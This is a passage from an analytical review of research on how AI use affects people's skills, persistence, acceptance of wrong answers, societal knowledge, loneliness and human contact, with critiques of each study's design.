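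Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
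| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the two who scored 86% may have been more curious or more skilled. The experiment also lasted about an hour and measured whether people learned a new skill rather than whether they lost one they already had.

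### Giving up sooner

People also need persistence to carry out what they decide. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems, which participants could skip.

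| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved without AI, after using it | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved without AI, never had it | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had it | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could solve three without understanding fractions. This excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, which excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, the effect size for solving problems fell from 0.45 to 0.20, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

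In the second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who used it for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by the group that never had AI. This fits the other studies, but people who ask for hints may differ from people who ask for answers. Participants who had AI but ignored it solved 89%, more than the group without AI. Neither of these groups used AI, so differences between the people in them must matter.

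Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. A simpler explanation is that the participants were annoyed at having just lost a helpful tool, and had little reason to keep trying because their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Paying for correct answers would show whether they were unable to solve the problems or just unwilling. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, with the test immediately afterwards, so they can't show whether daily use makes people less persistent in general.

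### Experienced doctors

Only a few studies examine skills that people had already mastered. The Safety Report cites the best known, a Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). During a colonoscopy, endoscopists look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in its search.

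The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the system to point things out and searched less carefully without it. But the patients may also have changed. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 35% of patients over 60 and 15% of younger ones. If the share of over-60s fell from 67% to 37%, the overall rate would fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in the doctors' skill. An age shift that large would be easy to notice, and the link with AI remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors. But several smaller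 changes, including ones nobody recorded, could account for part of the fall.

Introducing the system first at randomly chosen centres and later at the others would help rule this out. Even then, three months is too short to tell a lost skill from a lapse of attention that doctors would correct once they knew about it.

### Brain recordings and surveys

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attracted far more attention than its evidence justifies. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions. Eighteen people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tool. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. Only 18 people attended a fourth session, in which ChatGPT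 users wrote without it, and the differences did not completely disappear. The researchers called the result "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the original study needed about 159 people. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without explaining clearly how they corrected for running so many. If there were no real effects, 1,000 uncorrected tests would give about 50 "significant" results. The original paper also reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in two places. Weaker connectivity can also result from a change of strategy or lower motivation, so it doesn't show that a brain has become less capable.

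The finding about quotations is more straightforward, but the obvious explanation is that people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences a chatbot wrote for them. Stanković and colleagues point out that people in the search-engine group quoted their essays just as well as those in the group with no tool, which counts against the idea that any outside help creates a cognitive debt.

Surveys, such as the one of 666 people in the Safety Report, have larger samples but can't establish causation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues in which office workers who often used AI reported less mental effort and a shift from doing tasks to overseeing them.

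Such results could appear even if AI had no effect, because heavy users may already differ from light users. Suppose 50 people who enjoy hard thinking score 80 on a critical-thinking questionnaire and 50 who don't enjoy it score 60. If ten of the first group and 40 of the second become heavy AI users, heavy users will average 64 and light users 76, a gap of 12 points, even though nobody's thinking has changed. Some evidence suggests that people do sort themselves this way. In an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted AI less often. A third factor, such as a heavy workload, could also lead people both to use AI more and to think less carefully.

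### Accepting wrong answers

The last step in the chain is losing the ability to judge what the AI produces. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how well people judge AI answers, but didn't follow them over time. Participants answered seven questions of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, five machines take five minutes to make five parts, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five.

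In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult a GPT-4o assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have thought of the same wrong answers themselves. The drop in correct answers, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure. People were also more confident with the assistant (77%) than without it (65%), and their confidence was no lower when it had given them more wrong answers.

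Yet using the assistant was reasonable. If people treated a more reliable assistant in the same way, it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, since 31.5 + 0.36 × (71.0 − 31.5) is roughly 45.8. Current models are right far more often than that on short puzzles. Accepting their answers usually helps, so people have little reason to practise noticing the wrong ones.

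Shaw and Nave's data can't always distinguish cognitive surrender from more careful use, because a person who checked the AI's wrong answer and found it convincing looks the same as one who never checked. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

AI may also discourage people from admitting uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy. Someone who doesn't recognise the limits of their knowledge has no reason to seek a second opinion.

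### Which lost skills matter for autonomy

A sailor who never learned to find a ship's position from the stars can still decide where to sail and why. Satellite navigation gives the position, and the sailor can tell that something is wrong if it shows the ship on dry land. If the satellites fail, the sailor may be in danger, but being unable to navigate by the stars doesn't make their goals any less their own.

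Losing the ability to weigh reasons is different from losing a narrower skill, because people use it in every kind of choice, including what to delegate and whose advice to take. A chatbot can't make up for the loss, since the person would still have to judge whether its reasons were good. A lost skill therefore matters for autonomy if people need it to form their own aims, judge the help they get or act on their decisions, because authenticity and agency depend on this competence.

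Many skills are somewhere in between. Someone who can't do long division can use a calculator, but someone who doesn't understand percentages may not realize that a loan is a bad deal, or think to ask whether it is. Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction within programming. They expect remembering exact command syntax to matter less as AI improves, but finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts to remain necessary for supervising what AI writes. Similarly, a person can safely forget the conventions of a formal letter if they can still notice when its wording doesn't match what they mean.

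By this standard, the colonoscopy study provides little evidence about the doctors' autonomy, though the lost skill could matter a great deal to their patients. The same distinction applies to teaching. FutureEd describes a 2026 draft study, led by Bastani's co-author Alp Sungu, in which teachers' use of AI made their teaching worse. The harm was greatest for students whose teachers had been weaker to begin with, and those students also scored lower on final exams.

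The experiments on persistence and on accepting wrong answers come closer to testing self-direction, but they used fractions and puzzles, which have correct answers. None of these studies measured whether long-term AI users become worse at making choices that have no correct answer, such as choosing between a better-paid job and living near their parents.

It is also uncertain whether weighing reasons is a single ability. Other sceptics besides Sam Gilbert cite research on cognitive training, which suggests that practice mostly improves the task people practise. This is partly reassuring, because someone who stops writing essays may still judge a job offer well. But good judgment about jobs may not help with decisions about a pension. A person who asks AI about every financial decision could lose competence in that area while remaining capable in others.

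Existing methods are poorly suited to testing whether reliance on AI weakens these abilities. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they can do without AI. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown AI eroding learning at scale.

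### Hints, delays and thinking first

Designers can keep reliance on AI from weakening people's abilities by making sure they still practise. The guided tutor in Türkiye did this by withholding answers, which removed the harm but produced no gain over working alone. Other tutoring systems have done better. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an early test with 274 people, in which maths hints written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17%, compared with about 2% for no help.

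A later trial in British schools used LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, on the maths platform Eedi. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that it helped students correct their mistakes as well as human tutors did, and that its students did better on the topics that followed. The second result suggests that students had understood something they could use elsewhere. But the trial didn't follow students for months or use outside exams.

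The form of help can matter even within one system. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, gave students learning mathematical proof both a chatbot and a tool that commented on proofs they had written. Access to the system improved homework. Among students with little confidence in their ability, frequent use of the chatbot went with lower midterm scores, while frequent use of the proof reviewer, which required them to attempt a proof first, went with higher final exam scores. These are correlations, and students may have turned to the chatbot because they were already behind. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly found that AI mentoring could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it focused on strategy and was not allowed to supply answers.

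Most evidence on delays and on thinking first comes from studies of decisions and writing, such as the Chicago and Toronto research, rather than studies of lasting skills. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance on AI. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think, such as waiting for the AI's answer or committing to their own answer first. People who catch more of the AI's mistakes are judging better at that moment, but this doesn't show that they will judge better a year later.

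People may also avoid AI tools that make them do more of the work. "Overreliance in Writing Tasks" describes a study whose participants preferred automated help because it was easier, even though it was worse for their thinking. In a trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and a quarter still did after stricter instructions. A student whose AI tutor refuses to give an answer can open another chatbot. Liu and colleagues therefore doubt that study modes and time limits will be enough, and want developers to train AI to consider what users will be able to do later.

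That would not suit every request, since someone filling in a tax form usually just wants it finished. A person who wants to learn can turn on a study mode before starting.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Even if each person is right to rely on AI, everyone doing so could reduce what a society knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. People in the model need two kinds of knowledge to make a good decision. A patient choosing a treatment, for example, needs general medical knowledge and facts about their own case. The facts are worthless without the general knowledge, because nobody could interpret them.

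People have to make an effort to learn about their own case. The same effort adds a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes an unusual fault and posts the solution online. People gain almost nothing themselves from this contribution, so they ignore its benefit to others when they decide how much effort to make.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is its current accuracy, C is what people's effort adds and D is how fast the world changes, its accuracy in the next period is

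1 / (D + 1 / (X + C))

Suppose D is 0.1 and knowledge, X, starts at 5. If people add 5 each period, X stays at 1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 5. If they add nothing, X falls to 3.3 after one period, 2.5 after two and 2 after three.

In the model, an AI agent that gives people good advice about their own cases doesn't add to general knowledge, and it gives them less reason to make an effort to learn. If their contribution halved to 2.5 and stayed there, general knowledge would settle at about 3.9. But as general knowledge falls, learning about one's own case is worth less too, so people cut their effort again and general knowledge falls further.

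Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical value is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4%. Below that value, better AI lowers general knowledge to a new stable level. Above it, a society whose general knowledge falls below a tipping point slides towards having none. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and once the AI is accurate enough, the slide happens from any starting level.

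More accurate advice can therefore make people better off at first and worse off later, even if no one makes a mistake. According to the MIT Stone Center, the policy that follows from the model is a moratorium on such agents until knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on their accuracy.

The model shows that collapse is possible under its assumptions, not that it is likely. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. The paper cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. This fall and the fall in study time on ALEKS both fit the model's first step, but the elasticity can't be calculated from them without knowing how much the reward for effort fell. Some of the missing posts may also have been questions the site had already answered.

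Another objection is that Acemoglu and colleagues assume AI adds nothing to general knowledge, when some AI systems can already find new solutions. In an extension of their model where AI does contribute, knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero, provided that AI's contributions can't fully replace people's. That level depends on how much AI discovers, which is changing quickly.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make a single choice about effort and are then replaced, so no older person is there to teach a younger one. Robbins argues that including older people who teach would change the conclusions about stability. Real societies also pay teachers and researchers to maintain general knowledge, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that requirements such as long medical training make people's effort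 depend less on its immediate reward.

A cap on accuracy would give today's patients worse advice to protect knowledge for later ones, and "The tragedy of the cognitive commons" considers it politically infeasible. But the paper agrees with Acemoglu and colleagues on a different remedy, better ways to collect and share what people learn. In the model, this always helps because each person's effort then adds more to what everyone knows.

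## Whether talking to AI replaces or adds to human contact

Talking to a companion chatbot usually makes people feel less lonely for a while, but trials lasting three or four weeks have found no clear lasting benefit. When regular ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, they met other people slightly more often and became slightly less lonely. Heavy users tend to be lonelier than light users, though how much of the difference AI causes is uncertain.

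### What each explanation predicts

AI may replace human contact, as when a student stuck on an equation asks a chatbot instead of a classmate, or a widower spends the evening with a companion app instead of phoning his brother. It could also add to human contact, for instance by finishing someone's paperwork early enough for them to see friends. Or it may mostly provide conversation that people would otherwise lack, because those who talk to it most already had few others to talk to.

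| | AI displaces contact | AI supplements contact | AI fills a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People start using a chatbot | They see others less | They see others as much or more | Isolated people feel less lonely and see others as much as before |
| Regular users give AI up | They see others more | They see others as much or less | Isolated users feel lonelier |
| Heavy users compared with light users | Heavy users see others less | Heavy users see others as much or more | Heavy users see others less, and did so before they used AI |

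All three could be true of different people. A survey that compares heavy and light users at one moment can't show whether chatbots displace human contact or fill a gap where it was already missing, because in both cases heavy users would see less of other people. Someone can also become more isolated but less lonely. Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants, so it may decrease in someone who sees friends less often but is satisfied with a chatbot.

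### Relief after one conversation

In an experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one of several activities. One activity was talking to a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
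| Talking to an AI companion they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as the person did, while the small fall in loneliness after YouTube could be due to chance. But the person was a stranger, another online worker typing in the same chat window, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as an evening with a friend. The groups were also small, at 32 to 58 people each, partly because about half of the recruits failed a check that they had understood the questions. Including those people did not change the main results.

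A larger experiment in the same paper helps explain the relief. De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4 but with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring companion and by 2.1 points after one with a formal assistant, but did not fall after one with a chatbot that could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar. People felt far more "heard" by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25). Developers can evidently choose how much comfort a chatbot gives by changing its instructions.

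The researchers also ran a week-long study in which 314 people rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes with the companion each day. It fell by about six points on average during a session. Another 362 people rated their loneliness once a day without using the companion, and their loneliness declined over the week at least as steeply as the companion group's. The companion therefore relieved loneliness each day, but the relief did not visibly build up over the week.

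### Three weeks or a month of daily use

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested whether a companion chatbot affects the rest of someone's social life. They randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, the health of their social lives, or how they thought the task had affected their relationships.

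This is evidence against large effects in either direction, but not small ones. With about 78 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.45 and would usually miss one of 0.1. Ten minutes a day is also much less than many companion users spend.

After one week and again after two, however, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and someone to talk to than the word-game group. The gap had disappeared by the end. If companions satisfied the wish for company, as the displacement account suggests, it should have weakened. The conversations may have reminded people of what they were missing, or left them unsatisfied.

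Participants who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike. Those who saw it that way tended to say it had improved their interactions with family and friends. These are correlations between people's own impressions, and some people even attributed a mind to the word games. The trial also gives little support to the idea that companions are unusually addictive. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

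In a month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted some chatbots to seek a personal relationship with the user and others to avoid one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood slightly, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank with each session. After a month, they had brought no lasting improvement in well-being. People enjoyed these conversations less over time but stayed attached to the chatbot, so attachment is a poor sign that a chatbot is still helping someone.

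### Assigned use and chosen use

People often cite a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI as evidence that chatbots make people lonely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, such as what they were most grateful for; impersonal, such as how historical events had shaped technology; or whatever they liked). In total, 981 people completed the study.

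The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life. They did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum.

| What differed | Who decided | Results after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | The researchers | Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent |
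| Personal or free choice of topics | The researchers | People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent |
| Minutes per day | The participants | People who spent longer were lonelier, more dependent and saw others less |

The differences between the assigned groups were very small. For loneliness, they were only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They also come from a comparison that adjusts for how long people used the chatbot, which depended partly on the version they were assigned. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

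People usually quote the finding on minutes. It accounts for how lonely each person was at the start, which makes it stronger evidence than a single survey. But a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier in the fourth, even if the chatbot has no effect on him. The range of use was also narrow. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

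Across all nine groups, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also seeing slightly less of others. Every group had a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge. The changes would also fit a chatbot being a satisfying substitute for company. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the study recruited 2,539 people, so about three in five did not complete it.

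Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT outside experiments. They used a language model to search more than three million conversations for emotional signs, such as affection or requests for support. Among about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed a given sign rarely or never, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, the frequency of these signs stayed about the same or fell for most of these users, but rose for a small minority. An average over all users would therefore be a poor guide to the few who rely on ChatGPT emotionally.

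The two papers together show how comparing people who chose for themselves can mislead. In ordinary use, most emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were generally more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who already want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Heavy use and loneliness could go together for a similar reason.

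### How relief and loneliness can go together

Chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term even if their heavy users are lonely. Suppose a woman phones a friend most evenings, and her loneliness averages 40 out of 100. She then replaces the calls with a chatbot. Without the calls her loneliness rises to 46, and each chatbot session brings it back down to 40. A before-and-after test would show six points of relief every evening, yet she is never less lonely than her average when she phoned her friend.

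Now suppose a man with nobody to phone scores 60 for loneliness, and the chatbot brings him down to 54 each evening. He gets the same six points of relief, and in his case it is a real gain. A survey would show that both of them are lonelier than a light user who scores 30, but it wouldn't show which of the two the chatbot had helped.

There is some evidence for both patterns. Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier before the trial tended to have more emotional conversations during it, which suggests that loneliness leads people to seek comfort from chatbots. But Fang and colleagues found that, among people who saw little of others at the start, those assigned to discuss personal topics ended up seeing even less of them, which would mean that chatbot use displaced human contact for the people who had the least of it. But this was one of many comparisons in the study, and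 the effect was small.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

Taking AI away from people who already use it is a more direct test of displacement. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. Among the participants, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they were not mainly looking for company.

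The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| How often they met people in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 | Yes |

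These effects are small. If the groups had started out alike, a difference of 0.10 would mean that a random person who gave up AI for two weeks was less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But the gap in socialising time widened over the two weeks, so a longer break might have had a larger effect. Giving up AI did not significantly change people's general mood or broader well-being.

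The result supports the view that AI displaces human contact rather than adding to it by saving time. If AI had been freeing people to see their friends, giving it up should have meant longer working days and less time with friends. However, the study measured hours and not output, so it can't rule out that people got less done without AI.

About 42% of those who gave up AI for two weeks said their social lives had improved, and another 42% described little or no change. Nearly 8% said they had gone to other people for something they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe from relatives or ideas from colleagues. About 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. Giving up another website might have had the same effect.

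Lost time doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If AI only used up time that people would have spent with others, those who used it most each day should have benefited most from stopping, but they didn't. People who had been using ChatGPT the longest benefited more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become part of their routines. Someone who has asked a chatbot about every household problem for two years, for example, may no longer think of ringing a neighbour.

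The participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks received $80, compared with under $6 for one day. Some may have made an effort to see people because they thought that was the point of the study. More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, compared with 14%), which could distort the comparison if lonely people were more likely to leave one group than the other. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results. All the participants had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably missed the people most attached to it.

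Self-reports are another weakness. Two weeks after the study, the people who had given up AI for longer reported much lower use than the others. ChatGPT's records for the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. If people misjudge their chatbot use, they may also misjudge how much they see their friends.

In the same follow-up, they felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by about 0.18 standard deviations each. Autonomy here means feeling in charge of one's actions, which is narrower than directing one's own life. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the two weeks, so it would be worth repeating the study before relying on these results.

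The study could also have missed some of the harm from displacement, because it surveyed only the people who gave up AI. When a man asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning his sister, she misses the conversation too. Similarly, some programmers now take their questions to a private chat instead of a public forum. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow fell by a quarter, which means fewer exchanges between strangers as well as fewer published answers, though few people went there for company. On the other hand, a colleague may be glad to answer fewer simple questions.

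### Companion users a year later

People who seek out AI companions may differ from people who mainly use ChatGPT for work. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots by then, the number whose descriptions of the relationship involved companionship had risen from 173 to 217.

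People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to use them more intensively a year later, confide in them more, and turn to them more for companionship. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link between companion use and lower well-being.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion. For each standard deviation of more intensive companion use, well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact and another 0.06 lower for other reasons. The second figure was not statistically significant, but it is larger, so reduced contact may explain only a small part of the link between companion use and lower well-being. The researchers also measured companion use and in-person contact in the same survey, so people may have seen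 others less because they used companions, or may have turned to companions because they already saw others less, for example after a friend moved away.

Interviews suggest how AI might displace human contact. Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their romantic relationships with AI had been good for them. One woman said her companion had steadied her mood and helped her keep taking her medication. Another participant thought relationships with AI were "way better" than those with people because AI is nearly always positive. This is close to Sherry Turkle's fear that constant approval will make friends seem demanding. But interviews with people in such relationships leave out those who tried one and gave it up. Someone who prefers AI to their past partners may also have had bad partners.

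Following people for a year allows time for their human contact to decline, but only random assignment can show whether AI companions cause the decline. Researchers could ask Character.AI users to give up their companions for several months and offer half of them, chosen at random, help in meeting people. If those without help went back to old friends on their own, the companions had probably displaced those friends, but if they just spent more evenings alone, the companions had been taking up time they would otherwise have spent by themselves.

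### The range of emotions

A chatbot could relieve loneliness while narrowing the range of emotions a person has. The trials mostly recorded how good or bad people felt, not how varied their emotions were. Suppose a man notes his main emotion ten times in a week. He is content four times, and amused, irritated and sad twice each. After a month of talking to a chatbot, he is content eight times, amused once, irritated once and never sad. The share of pleasant moments has risen from 60% to 90%. But his emotional range has fallen from 0.96 to 0.46 on the measure of spread that Matz and colleagues used for film genres, where 1 would mean he felt all four emotions equally often.

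Whether that is a loss depends on what the man was sad about. He is probably better off if he was brooding over an old insult, but if he was sad because a friend was ill, the sadness might have led him to visit. Loneliness can also be useful, because it prompts people to look for company.

In Fang and colleagues' trial, the engaging voice sounded happier than the neutral one and used more positive language, but participants expressed their feelings about equally to both. This suggests that a cheerful chatbot doesn't necessarily make its users sound cheerful. Participants revealed more about themselves in text than by voice, perhaps because people can type about private matters in public places. These measures counted signs such as sharing a problem or asking for support, so they can't show whether people expressed many different emotions or the same few repeatedly.

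Suggested wording may have a more direct effect on tone, because the user can send it unchanged. The "joyous celebrations" at Diwali in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment suggest how this could happen. If a woman's messages to her friends all become equally warm and upbeat, her friends may not notice when she is hurt or exhausted, and would have less reason to ask about her feelings even if they are as varied as ever.

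Researchers could measure both with existing methods. Zhao and colleagues sent participants short daily surveys about their emotions and social lives. A similar study could ask people to name each emotion they had felt that day, collect the messages they were willing to share, and compare those who wrote with AI suggestions to those who wrote without them. It would also have to ask participants whether they were glad of any change.

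### Children and teenagers

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. These figures don't show how much time teenagers spend with companions or what they would otherwise be doing.

The trials of companions and of giving up AI can't fill that gap, because they studied adults. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were 40 years old on average, and those in Guingrich and Graziano's were between 18 and 72. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but that pattern may not extend to people under 18. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends, so displacement could do them more harm than it does adults. A companion could also be more valuable to a shy or bullied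 teenager, if it gives them somewhere to practise.

In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel sees some benefits in AI companions but also significant risks of dependency, manipulation and harm in a crisis. The panel accepts that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human interaction does, but warns that systems designed to keep people engaged can reinforce negative emotions and encourage people to rely on them too much. Companions also collect very private information. The panel finds that the use of companions, and of chatbots for mental health advice, is far ahead of the evidence, safety standards and regulation.

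The panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use AI chatbots for therapy or companionship. In Chatterji and colleagues' study, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection, but both figures can be right because someone can ask for comfort once a month and for practical help every day. The panel also reports that studies have documented harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and that court cases allege that chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal users led to deaths. Such cases are rare enough that a trial with a few hundred people would probably miss them, so a small average effect on loneliness is not evidence that AI companions are safe for someone in crisis.

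The panel expects the risks that adults face to be stronger for children. It is also concerned that talking AI toys could displace the human interaction that young children need to develop. A toddler learns to take turns in conversation from people who sometimes misunderstand or want to talk about something else, and a toy that always answers may offer less practice at this. But a toy might add to the conversation at home if a parent joins in, so researchers would need to record how much the family talks with and without it.

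The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. By then, some teenagers will have been talking to AI companions for several years. Randomly assigning young people to start using them would be hard to justify, but researchers could ask volunteers who already use them to stop for a school term, with their parents' agreement. Classmates and teachers could then say whether the volunteers had become easier to talk to.

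## Whether AI differs from writing, television, search and social media

Some earlier technologies narrowed people's lives, though mostly by small amounts. Television reduced participation in village groups in Indonesia. Concerns about search engines, navigation devices and the early internet weakened when researchers repeated or extended the first studies. AI differs from these technologies most clearly because it does part of the user's writing and thinking and replies like a person. There is some evidence that both differences matter in the short term, but it is unknown whether they make the long-term effects larger.

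### Search engines and memory

Nobody measured how writing affected memory in Plato's day, but when search engines raised a similar worry, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner tested it in four experiments, published in *Science* in 2011. People remembered a fact less well when they expected to be able to look it up later, but they were better at remembering where to find it. In one experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to identify the colour of each word on a screen. After hard questions, words such as "Google" slowed them down more than other words, perhaps because not knowing an answer had made them think of the internet.

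A 2018 attempt to replicate the finding about hard questions failed, according to *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in FORRT's record of replications. The difference was in the original direction, but chance would produce one at least that large about 45% of the time. The attempt was part of a project that repeated 21 prominent experiments. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), eight of the replications failed, and the effects were about half as large as in the original studies.

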